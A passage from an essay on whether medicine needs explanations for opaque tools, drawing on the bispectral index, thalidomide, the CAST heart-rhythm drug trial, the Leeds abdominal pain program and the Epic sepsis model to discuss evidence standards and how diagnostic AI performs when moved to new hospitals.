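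B-Aware found a benefit even though its patients were given relaxants. This is possible because a trial measures the average effect, and a monitor can prevent some cases of awareness while missing others. One of the two patients who woke in the index group had readings of 79 to 82, which should have prompted the anaesthetist to give more of the drug. The other had readings of 55 to 59, inside the recommended range.

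### Ketamine

The index can also be too high. Lee and colleagues found that a burst of muscle activity during surgery could push it above 60 no matter how deep the anaesthesia was. They list other causes of misleading readings, including pacemakers, warming blankets, low blood sugar and the anaesthetic ketamine.

Most anaesthetics slow the brain's waves. Ketamine, which acts mainly on a different receptor, tends to increase fast activity, so the index may rise as the patient becomes more deeply anaesthetised. An anaesthetist who relied on the index would then give more anaesthetic than the patient needed. In Connor's version of the formula, fast waves raise the score whatever their cause, which makes the index's error easy to understand. Predicting that error would also have required recordings of ketamine's effects on the brain.

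### MRI scanners and laboratory tests

Abgrall and colleagues mention MRI scanners and laboratory tests as black boxes that doctors already use. The bispectral index shows why such examples need to be distinguished from one another, since everyone in the room could be unable to explain a tool for any of three reasons.

Sometimes the user doesn't know how a device works but other people do, as with MRI. The physicists who understand the scanners work in universities and rival companies as well as for the manufacturer. They can tell a hospital in advance that a metal implant will distort the image.

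Aspect did not disclose the weights used to calculate the bispectral index, so an anaesthetist in 2005 could not have learned them from a textbook or a physicist. Aspect's engineers knew the weights, but they worked for the company selling the monitor, and nobody outside it could check what they said. The Epic sepsis model is another undisclosed formula.

Connor's work ended most of the secrecy about the index, but researchers still cannot fully explain why low-gamma activity usually fades as people lose consciousness, because the mechanism of anaesthetics remains uncertain.

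Each kind of ignorance needs a different remedy. A user can ask an expert, a regulator can require an owner to disclose a secret formula, and only research can discover what nobody knows. Disclosure worked well for the index because its formula fits into 64 lines. *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* describes how researchers later used Connor's version to calculate the index from 1,381 recordings of 70 volunteers, whom they woke repeatedly and asked what they had just experienced. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would also let outsiders test it, but would not make it understandable.

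Outsiders can challenge a formula if they can read it, as they did with one used to test kidney function. Laboratories use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A version of the equation published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so their kidneys appeared to filter blood about 16% better than those of other patients with the same blood result. Abgrall and colleagues cite the use of race in these calculations as a cause of unequal diagnosis. Critics could see the multiplier and argue against it, and in 2021 American kidney specialists recommended an equation without it. If a company had kept the equation secret, the critics would first have had to discover that the multiplier existed.

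MRI also has an advantage that does not depend on physicists, because it produces an image in which a radiologist can point to the tumour. This satisfies Chan's condition that a doctor should be able to confirm an opaque result independently. The index alone gives an anaesthetist no such evidence, but the underlying brain waves do. In the awake volunteers, these waves looked the same after paralysis as before, apart from the missing signals from muscles and eye movements, so an anaesthetist trained to read them could have seen that the index was wrong.

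Software that predicts an event is harder to check in this way. Abgrall and colleagues describe the Hypotension Prediction Index, a machine-learning product that analyses the pulse wave in an artery to warn anaesthetists of an approaching fall in blood pressure. They consider it effective, although its output has no straightforward physiological explanation. If the anaesthetist gives a drug after an alarm and the pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented a fall or the alarm was false. Finding out whether the alarm helps patients would take a randomised trial.

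## Thalidomide and heart-rhythm drugs

Aspirin, lithium and general anaesthetics make good precedents partly because doctors still use them. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Its mechanism was also unknown, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Thirty years later, heart specialists gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. They knew how these drugs affected the heart and had good reason to expect fewer deaths, but a trial found that more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

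### How little Grünenthal tested

In 1956 Grünenthal's researchers reported that thalidomide calmed mice without upsetting their balance, and that a dose of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill them. They also found that 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half the mice. Some people used the older drugs for suicide, so a sedative without a fatal dose would have been an advance.

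The mice survived because they absorbed very little of the drug. *The History of Thalidomide* explains that thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, and that the researchers never measured how much reached the animals' blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold thalidomide in Britain, suspected this, and some months later he tried a finely ground form in sugar solution and found it highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar syrup as safe for children.

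The evidence from patients was also weak. A doctor gave thalidomide to 300 people without a placebo group, and the report omitted how long they took it. Nobody gave it to pregnant animals before it went on sale, although researchers already knew how to run such a test. A 1954 report on another sedative, meprobamate, described feeding the drug to rats for months, mating them and examining their young.

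After thalidomide was withdrawn, Somers gave it to pregnant rabbits and within five months reported young with shortened front legs, much like the deformities in human babies. A test in rats might have been less clear, because exposed embryos more often died in the womb, which showed up only as smaller litters, and rats tend to eat deformed young before anyone can count them.

### Three babies in Sydney

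The first sign of trouble with thalidomide was nerve damage in adults. In October 1959 a German neurologist asked Grünenthal whether the drug could harm nerves. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", though its representatives had been hearing of cold hands, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 doctors knew of at least 1,300 cases.

German paediatricians were meanwhile seeing babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. The condition had been so rare that a Munich doctor who saw a case in 1959 found no other in a Bavarian institution's records going back to 1913. By August 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that such defects were ten times as common in Hamburg as before.

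Doctors were slow to identify the cause. When Lenz asked one family about medicines, they sent a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. Some mothers had taken it unknowingly in a flu remedy. Another paediatrician, Weicker, found thalidomide in five of 20 case histories but dropped the idea because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births. In November Lenz learned that two more mothers had taken it. Weicker then rechecked his growing collection and found 34 cases involving the drug. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal in mid-November, and the drug soon left the German and British markets.

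In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride had reached the same conclusion five months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similar limb defects. He had never seen such a case before at the hospital, which had 4,000 births a year. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken. Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* partly credits a midwife, Pat Sparrow. The hospital stopped using the drug, but a professor of pharmacology thought the evidence was too weak to justify the cost of animal tests.

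McBride later reported severe defects in almost 20% of babies exposed to thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. The ratio is about 13, above the threshold of 10 that Glasziou and colleagues proposed for accepting an effect without a randomised trial. A leading expert on birth defects still had doubts in April 1962 because some women who took the drug had healthy babies. Thalidomide turned out to do its damage only during a couple of weeks early in pregnancy. The clearest proof was that the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn.

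The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for the application, had noticed the German reports of side effects and kept asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. But Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the American company had already sent doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients received them. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of them reported babies with deformities.

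### Cereblon and the drug's second career

Nobody knew how thalidomide deformed limbs until Ito, Ando and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of a primary target of thalidomide teratogenicity*, found that it binds to a protein called cereblon. Cells attach a small tag to proteins they no longer need, which marks them for destruction. Cereblon helps determine which proteins are tagged. When thalidomide binds to it, the cell tags and destroys proteins it still needs. Later researchers found that one of these is SALL4, which helps limbs form. People who inherit a faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have similar defects.

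By 2010 doctors had been using thalidomide again for decades. In 1965 Jacob Sheskin, a physician in Israel, gave it as a sedative to patients with a painful complication of leprosy, and it treated the complication itself well. The FDA allowed its sale for this purpose in 1998, but required doctors and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests. Doctors also use the drug against multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, where destroying certain proteins harms the cancer cells.

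For 45 years, thalidomide successfully treated leprosy, but nobody could explain how, much like lithium for mood. People understood the drug no better in 1998 than in 1957, but it had become safe enough to sell because doctors had learned, from the children it injured, who must not take it.

Thalidomide is therefore a weak argument for demanding explanations. No laboratory in 1957 could have found cereblon, but tests on a few pregnant rabbits would probably have revealed the danger. The case better supports testing a product on every group of people likely to use it.

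### The precedents that nobody cites

Unexplained drugs that are still in use are a biased sample, mostly successes, because doctors abandon the failures. London's examples of unexplained treatments, aspirin and lithium, are both still in use, as are paracetamol and metformin, which McCoy and colleagues add.

An FDA review of older drugs gives a rough idea of how many failures such a list leaves out. A 1962 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, required the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 without proof that they worked. By 1984 it had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. A US Supreme Court judgment describes one group, drugs containing citrus bioflavonoids, which companies sold to stop bleeding from fragile blood vessels. One expert panel found no proof that they worked for any medical use, and the company that went to court offered no well-controlled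 studies.

About three in ten of the reviewed products did not work for what their makers claimed. Someone who looked at a pharmacy shelf after the review would have seen hardly any of these, and might have concluded that doctors' experience was an excellent guide. Some of the products had a theory behind them, so the figure measures the risk of accepting drugs without good trials, not the risk of accepting them without a known mechanism.

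London's argument holds despite the selection problem because it doesn't require successes to be typical. London argues that people may use an unexplained product after careful tests, and a single good example is enough to show that a missing explanation doesn't rule out use. The failures also support this argument, since tests exposed them. The selection problem does defeat a looser argument, sometimes made, that medicine has always used black boxes and this has worked out well.

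### What drug law asks for

Before 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object in time. Congress changed both rules in October 1962 with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The FDA now had to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of its claimed effect. The law defines this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts.

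The law lists six grounds for refusing a drug: missing safety tests, evidence of danger, poor manufacturing, insufficient information, lack of proof that the drug works, and misleading labels. None of them concerns how the drug works. For more than sixty years, American law has been consistent with London's position, requiring evidence of a drug's effect without requiring an explanation for it.

Federal regulations (eCFR) require the label of an older drug to say so if its mode of action is unknown. Newer labels have a numbered heading for the mechanism. In 2012 Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. The figures differ because researchers may know which molecule a drug binds to without knowing why this helps the patient. Most approved drugs have at least an accepted outline of how they work,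 so aspirin before 1971 and lithium today are exceptions.

The new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug worked as a sleeping pill. Other parts of the law addressed the problem more directly. They required companies to submit reports of tests, including animal tests, before trying a drug on people, and required doctors in trials to account for the patients who received it.

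Critics complained that the law kept useful drugs from patients. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. This fall is hard to interpret because the law was meant to keep out drugs like the bioflavonoids, and the total doesn't separate those from drugs that would have helped.

### Clearance by resemblance

Most diagnostic AI reaches American hospitals by the substantial-equivalence route that Aspect used for the bispectral index. The older device in the comparison may have reached the market by resembling a still older one, so a line of products can go back to a device that nobody tested in a trial.

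Three research groups have assessed how much evidence these products have. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, and Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's published documents on each device. Both found that about 97% of the devices came through the equivalence route. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for links to registered trials and for published results.

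| Count | Devices authorised up to | Total | With prospective evidence | With a randomised trial | With patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2023 | 691 | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | August 2024 | 903 | 53 | 12 | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | December 2025 | 1,357 | 30 | Not counted | 3 |

The newest count covers the most devices but finds the fewest with prospective evidence, which shows how much the result depends on the method. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from the FDA's pages, so they would miss a trial that began after clearance or that nobody registered. They describe all 34 trials they found as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 218 had no clinical study, and for another 180 the companies didn't say whether they had done one.

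The totals also include products that are not diagnostic models. Lin and colleagues' list contains whole PET scanners, for example, and nobody would expect a trial to show that a new scanner's image processing saves lives. Even if only one device in ten makes the sort of diagnosis that ought to have such a trial, three would still be only about 2% of those devices.

Thin evidence may lead to recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that AI devices with missing information about their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Recall rates also differed by product type. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12% of the devices that included hardware and 2% of those that were purely software. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a separate study that counted 182 recalls among 950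 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast all this with drugs, which they think nobody can adopt without proof of clinical impact, but drug law requires less than that. The 1962 amendments require proof that a drug has the effect its label claims, but that effect can be a change in a measurement. The FDA approved encainide and flecainide in the 1980s on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

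### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide partly block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. This makes the cells harder to excite and stops most of the extra beats. Doctors reasoned that the drugs would therefore prevent sudden deaths, and prescribed them before anyone had tested whether they did.

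The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that 27 centres planned to include 4,400 people. Eligible patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Everyone first took one or more of three drugs openly (the third was moricizine) while doctors recorded their heartbeat. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only those patients went on to the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or to a placebo.

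In April 1989, the CAST investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
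| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them. The investigators continued with moricizine and changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk, who seemed to have more to gain. They stopped the moricizine part in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), a journal article on the interim results, notes that drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, with no indication of such a serious effect. Heart patients often die, so a death on the drug looked like a death from the disease. At the rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, a difference too small to notice in a single practice. Watching for milder symptoms would not have helped,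 because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were equally common with and without the drugs.

McBride suspected thalidomide after only three babies, because he had never seen their condition at the hospital before. Errors by a diagnostic model are more like the deaths in CAST, because a cancer that a model misses looks the same as one that a doctor misses. A hospital could use a harmful model for years without suspecting it unless someone compared its patients with similar patients diagnosed without the model.

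### Accuracy as a surrogate endpoint

CAST supports London's warning about plausible theories as strongly as any example in the 2019 essay. Cardiologists understood how the drugs affected heart cells, the drugs had that effect, and patients died. If doctors had waited for a trial before prescribing the drugs, as London recommends, fewer people would have died.

But the trial also counts against a careless use of London's argument. Doctors had treated extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for death, and every patient in the main part of CAST had responded well by that measure. Nobody could blame the deaths on a failure to suppress the beats. A treatment's effect on an outcome has two parts:

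effect on deaths = effect through the surrogate + effect by all other routes.

A good result on the surrogate gives information only about the drug's effect through the surrogate, and only if changing the surrogate changes the outcome. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case removing them would not have prevented deaths. Meanwhile, the drugs killed people by another route, which the investigators did not know when they published their final results in 1991. The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow electrical signals, and a slow signal in scarred muscle can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm.

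Abulibdeh and colleagues classify diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate endpoint, and 28 of their 34 trials used a surrogate as the main result rather than a direct measure of benefit to patients. A more accurate model may lead to better treatment, but it may also find disease that would never have caused harm, or overwhelm staff with false alarms.

Unlike a drug, however, software can harm patients only through what people do with its output, and people can observe most of that, so there is less room for surprises. If trials have already shown that treating a disease early saves lives, a model that finds the same kind of patients more reliably will probably save lives too. In such cases, accuracy is likely to be a better surrogate than extra heartbeats were. It is a poor surrogate when a model finds milder cases than those in the treatment trials, or when nobody knows what doctors will do with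 the result. Trials of AI in breast screening have begun to test this.

### Do causal claims need mechanisms?

Some philosophers think medicine cannot do without reasoning from mechanisms, even though CAST seems to count against it. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way and that some mechanism connects them. This is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis.

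Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to chance or to a hidden third factor, as with the priest's visits that predicted deaths in intensive care. Nobody mistakes those visits for a cause, because they have no plausible way of killing a patient. A mechanism may be real but outweighed by another that nobody has noticed. CAST fits the thesis quite well on this reading, because the doctors who prescribed the drugs had a mechanism but no evidence that patients on them died less often.

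Unexplained drugs are the obvious objection to the thesis. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before Vane found out how, and the 1970 trial convinced many psychiatrists that lithium prevents relapses. Defenders reply that researchers need evidence that a mechanism exists, but need not know its details. A large, well-run randomised trial provides some of that evidence by ruling out other explanations. This reply answers the objection, but if a trial can satisfy both requirements by itself, the thesis gives no reason to reject an opaque model that has passed such a trial.

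The philosopher Jeremy Howick is more sceptical of reasoning from mechanisms. In work published in 2011, Howick accepts that good comparative studies can establish that a treatment works without any evidence of a mechanism, and uses heart-rhythm drugs to show how reasoning from mechanisms can mislead. Howick argues that most such reasoning has gaps between the treatment and the outcome or ignores how the body may react, but would still count it as evidence when it has no gaps and allows for the body's complexity. Ordinary medical practice is closer to this view. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, observe that rankings of medical evidence have placed reasoning from mechanisms below statistical evidence.

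Both sides could agree about many diagnostic models, because the mechanism that matters for patients is mostly outside the software. A hospital might claim that a model prevents strokes because the model flags a patient, a doctor orders a scan, the scan confirms the problem and a treatment removes it. Researchers can study each step without understanding the network's weights. The weights matter more for the claim that the model responds to the disease and not to something that happens to accompany it.

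### Carrying a result over to other patients

Mechanisms are perhaps most useful for deciding whether a result from one group applies to another. The first CAST report concluded that nobody knew whether its findings applied to patients unlike those in the trial. Cardiologists still had to decide, and they now avoid flecainide in people whose hearts have been damaged by a heart attack or another disease, but give it to some people with atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, whose hearts are otherwise healthy. They make this distinction largely because of the theory that scarred muscle makes the drug dangerous.

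Under American law, the FDA may approve a treatment for nerve gas or anthrax exposure on animal evidence, because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to test it. One condition is that scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the treatment prevents it. Without a human trial, this understanding is the main reason to think that people will respond as the animals did.

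Knowing how a drug works can help researchers interpret animal tests, as thalidomide shows. Mice are much less sensitive to the drug than people are, and for decades nobody knew why. After the discovery of the protein cereblon, researchers found that the mouse version differs from the human one at a position that affects how the drug works. A toxicologist who knew this in 1957 would have seen that healthy baby mice were not evidence that the drug was safe in human pregnancy.

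In 2013 Howick, with Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, argued that mechanisms often fail at this task too. Researchers usually know a mechanism only in part, and the unknown part may be what differs between two groups. Howick and his colleagues preferred a study in the new group. Such a study is slow and expensive for a drug, but a hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own past patients before relying on it, by comparing the output with what doctors eventually found. This test costs far less than repeating CAST, though it measures accuracy and not deaths.

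## The Leeds abdominal pain program and the Epic sepsis model in new hospitals

Diagnostic programs lost accuracy in new hospitals long before they were built from neural networks. In 1961 the American physician Homer Warner published a program that calculated the probabilities of different diseases from a patient's symptoms. Lasko, Strobl and Stead recount in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) that it did badly on patients from elsewhere. Two researchers then found the same problem in data from three sites.

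The cause is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. People expect this in a new hospital, but Lasko and colleagues also count the same hospital at a later date as a new site, because its patients, equipment and practices may have changed.

### What can differ between hospitals

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. The group calls these changes drift and divides them into three kinds:

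- Covariate drift is a change in the features the model receives. The patients may be older, or a new scanner may produce brighter images.
- Target drift is a change in how common the disease is, or in how the hospital labels it. Pneumonia, for example, became far more common during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between features and disease. If new guidelines lower the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, a result that used to mean "healthy" now means "diabetic".

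A change in how common the disease is can make a model misleading even if it handles each patient as well as before. The model in the earlier example had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the specialist clinic, where 20% of people had the disease, 69% of those it flagged were ill. If a general practice used the same model and 2% of its patients had the disease, then out of 1,000 patients the model would flag 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16% of the flagged patients would be ill.

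If nothing else has changed, this is easy to correct:

new odds of disease = old odds × (odds in the new population ÷ odds in the old one).

A flagged patient in the clinic had odds of 180 to 80, or 2.25. An average patient's odds are 0.25 in the clinic and about 0.02 in the general practice, so a flagged patient's odds fall in the same proportion, to about 0.18, which is the same 16% probability.

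Usually something else has changed too, such as the proportion of cases that are advanced. If a model finds 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, its sensitivity is 88% in a clinic where 80% of cases are advanced and 67% in one where 20% are. Lasko and colleagues point out that a change in the mix of cases can also improve a model's results, and that a developer could inflate its accuracy by filling the test set with easy cases.

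Hospitals also differ in what they record. Doctors order many tests because they suspect something, so the existence of a result is itself a clue to the diagnosis. That clue is weaker in a hospital that gives everyone the test. A powerful model can also learn to use clues such as whether a test took place at a weekend or which doctor ordered it. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* mentions a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

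Lasko and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. But a radiologist who changes jobs knows that the colleagues and scanners are different, while a locked model keeps using the old associations.

### A program anyone could inspect

In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program, later called AAPHelp, to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms on a paper form, and someone entered them into the computer. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first machine weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to give an answer.

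The program used a table showing how often past patients with each disease had had each symptom. For every disease on its list, it calculated

share of patients with the disease × share of those who had symptom 1 × share who had symptom 2 × …

and then scaled the results so that they added up to 100%.

In the team's first large test, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no identifiable cause. Suppose the program's table showed a certain kind of tenderness in 80% of people with appendicitis and 20% of those with unexplained pain. For a patient with that tenderness, the products are 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 for unexplained pain, so between these two diagnoses the program would give appendicitis a probability of 70%. If doctors at another hospital found the same tenderness in 40% of people with unexplained pain, the correct probability there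 would be 53%, but the program would still print 70%.

Anyone could check this arithmetic or look up a figure in the table, so the program was not opaque.

The Leeds team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients, without showing the doctors its answers. Its leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. When de Dombal's group and doctors at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen tried the program there in 1976, its accuracy was 65%.

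Andrew Lea and David Jones explained the drop in a 2024 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which *A Country Doctor Reads* quotes at length. Pancreatitis took different forms in the two cities, possibly because people drank differently. Patients also described their pain differently. The Leeds data left out people with infected fallopian tubes or urinary tract stones because of how patients moved through the hospital there, while the Copenhagen patients included them. *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data', Machine Learning*, by Lilford, who later worked with de Dombal, adds differences in age, sex and referral.

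Being able to read the program did not prevent any of this. Only a study of patients in Copenhagen could show that a figure in the table was wrong for that city. Openness helped in smaller ways. A Danish surgeon could see from the list of diseases that the program would never diagnose a urinary stone, and once Danish figures existed, a programmer could put them in the table.

Later versions used data from several countries. Adams, Chan and colleagues tested one, based on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries, at eight English hospitals (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986).

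| Where the program was tested | Cases | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Copenhagen, 1976 | Not given | 65% | Not given |
| Eight English hospitals, published 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 65.3% (first doctor, over the whole test period) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, published 1989 | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Adams and colleagues' 68.2% leaves out cases that the doctor thought too obvious to enter, and including them raised it to just over 70%. Their doctors were also more junior than those in Leeds, which they give as a reason for the less impressive results. The Scottish figures come from Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), which concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

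Patients in the English study nevertheless seemed to benefit. After the program arrived, the first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Because the comparison was with the previous period, other changes may have contributed. In four of the hospitals, the researchers also tested parts of the package separately. Doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the paper form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form alone, and Wong and colleagues report that adding feedback to the form did nearly as well as the full package.

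Over 15 years at a Scottish hospital, the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55%, while the junior doctors' accuracy stayed the same. One of the original Leeds researchers remembers that doctors gradually stopped using it for obvious cases, which could explain much of the drop. If a program was right about 90% of obvious cases and 55% of hard ones, its accuracy would fall from 78% to 55% as the share of obvious cases fell from two-thirds to zero, even though it got no worse at either kind.

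Wong and colleagues say that later international studies of more than 15,000 patients found much smaller differences between sites, so more varied data probably helped. De Dombal had come to doubt that a program built on one hospital's data could ever work well in others, because large surveys showed that diseases varied so much in frequency and symptoms. Many hospitals also lost interest for practical reasons. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England tried such a system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after a year.

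### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so hospitals want to recognise it early. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the record and updates it during the stay. Epic did not publish the model's formula.

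Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with who developed sepsis across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays.

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

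With the alarm set at a score of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alarms were right, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also recognised many of the flagged sepsis cases without help. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

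Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Moving the alarm threshold would not have changed the area under the curve, which takes every possible threshold into account. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but given even more false alarms.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined rather than from Michigan's patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, the entries hospitals use to charge for treatment, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and do not correspond to what matters to patients. Lasko and colleagues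 also attribute at least part of the drop to the stricter definition. The model might have scored better in Michigan against billing codes, but that would not have made it more useful to a doctor who wanted to treat sepsis early.

In 2024, a second Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found that the model's accuracy depended on which scores they counted. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A test that includes the later scores can make a warning system look good even if its warnings come too late to be useful.

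In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and to depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. These changes address several of the criticisms, but two hospitals that follow the advice will have different models, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work at the other.

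### Do drug results travel better?

Grote uses failures of this sort to argue against London. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that doctors can learn from a good drug trial roughly what to expect in ordinary care, provided that it enrolled all the relevant groups of patients. A trial of a diagnostic model gives no such assurance, because the model's accuracy may drop even "in another hospital in the same city". If so, the two kinds of trial aren't equally good evidence, and London's appeal to a common standard is less reassuring than it sounds.

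Grote's example is the retinopathy model that had trouble with poorly lit photographs in Thai clinics. Emma Beede and colleagues studied its use there and found that it rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Patients might then have to travel to see a specialist, but the nurses knew at once that something was wrong. Michigan's missed sepsis cases are a better example of the danger, because no message alerted staff that the model had failed.

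Treatments can also work better in some places than in others. Shabir Madhi and colleagues reported in 2010 that a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, prevented 77% of severe cases in South Africa but only 49% in Malawi. It still prevented more illness in Malawi, where the disease was more common. The effectiveness of antibiotics varies even more, because a drug that cures an infection in one region may do nothing where the bacteria have become resistant.

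Doctors deal with resistance by testing locally. Hospital laboratories grow bacteria from their own patients, test antibiotics against the bacteria and tell doctors which drugs still work. Resistance has not led doctors to dismiss the original trials of penicillin or to demand a different standard of proof in antibiotic trials.

Grote is therefore describing a difference of degree, and mentions in a footnote that philosophers dispute how far the results of drug trials carry over. The difference still matters, because a drug's effect depends mainly on bodies and microbes, which are much the same in two hospitals a mile apart, while a model's accuracy also depends on cameras, forms and staff habits, which can differ between two floors of one building. Doctors have also known for decades to watch for resistant bacteria, but few would think to check a room's lighting.

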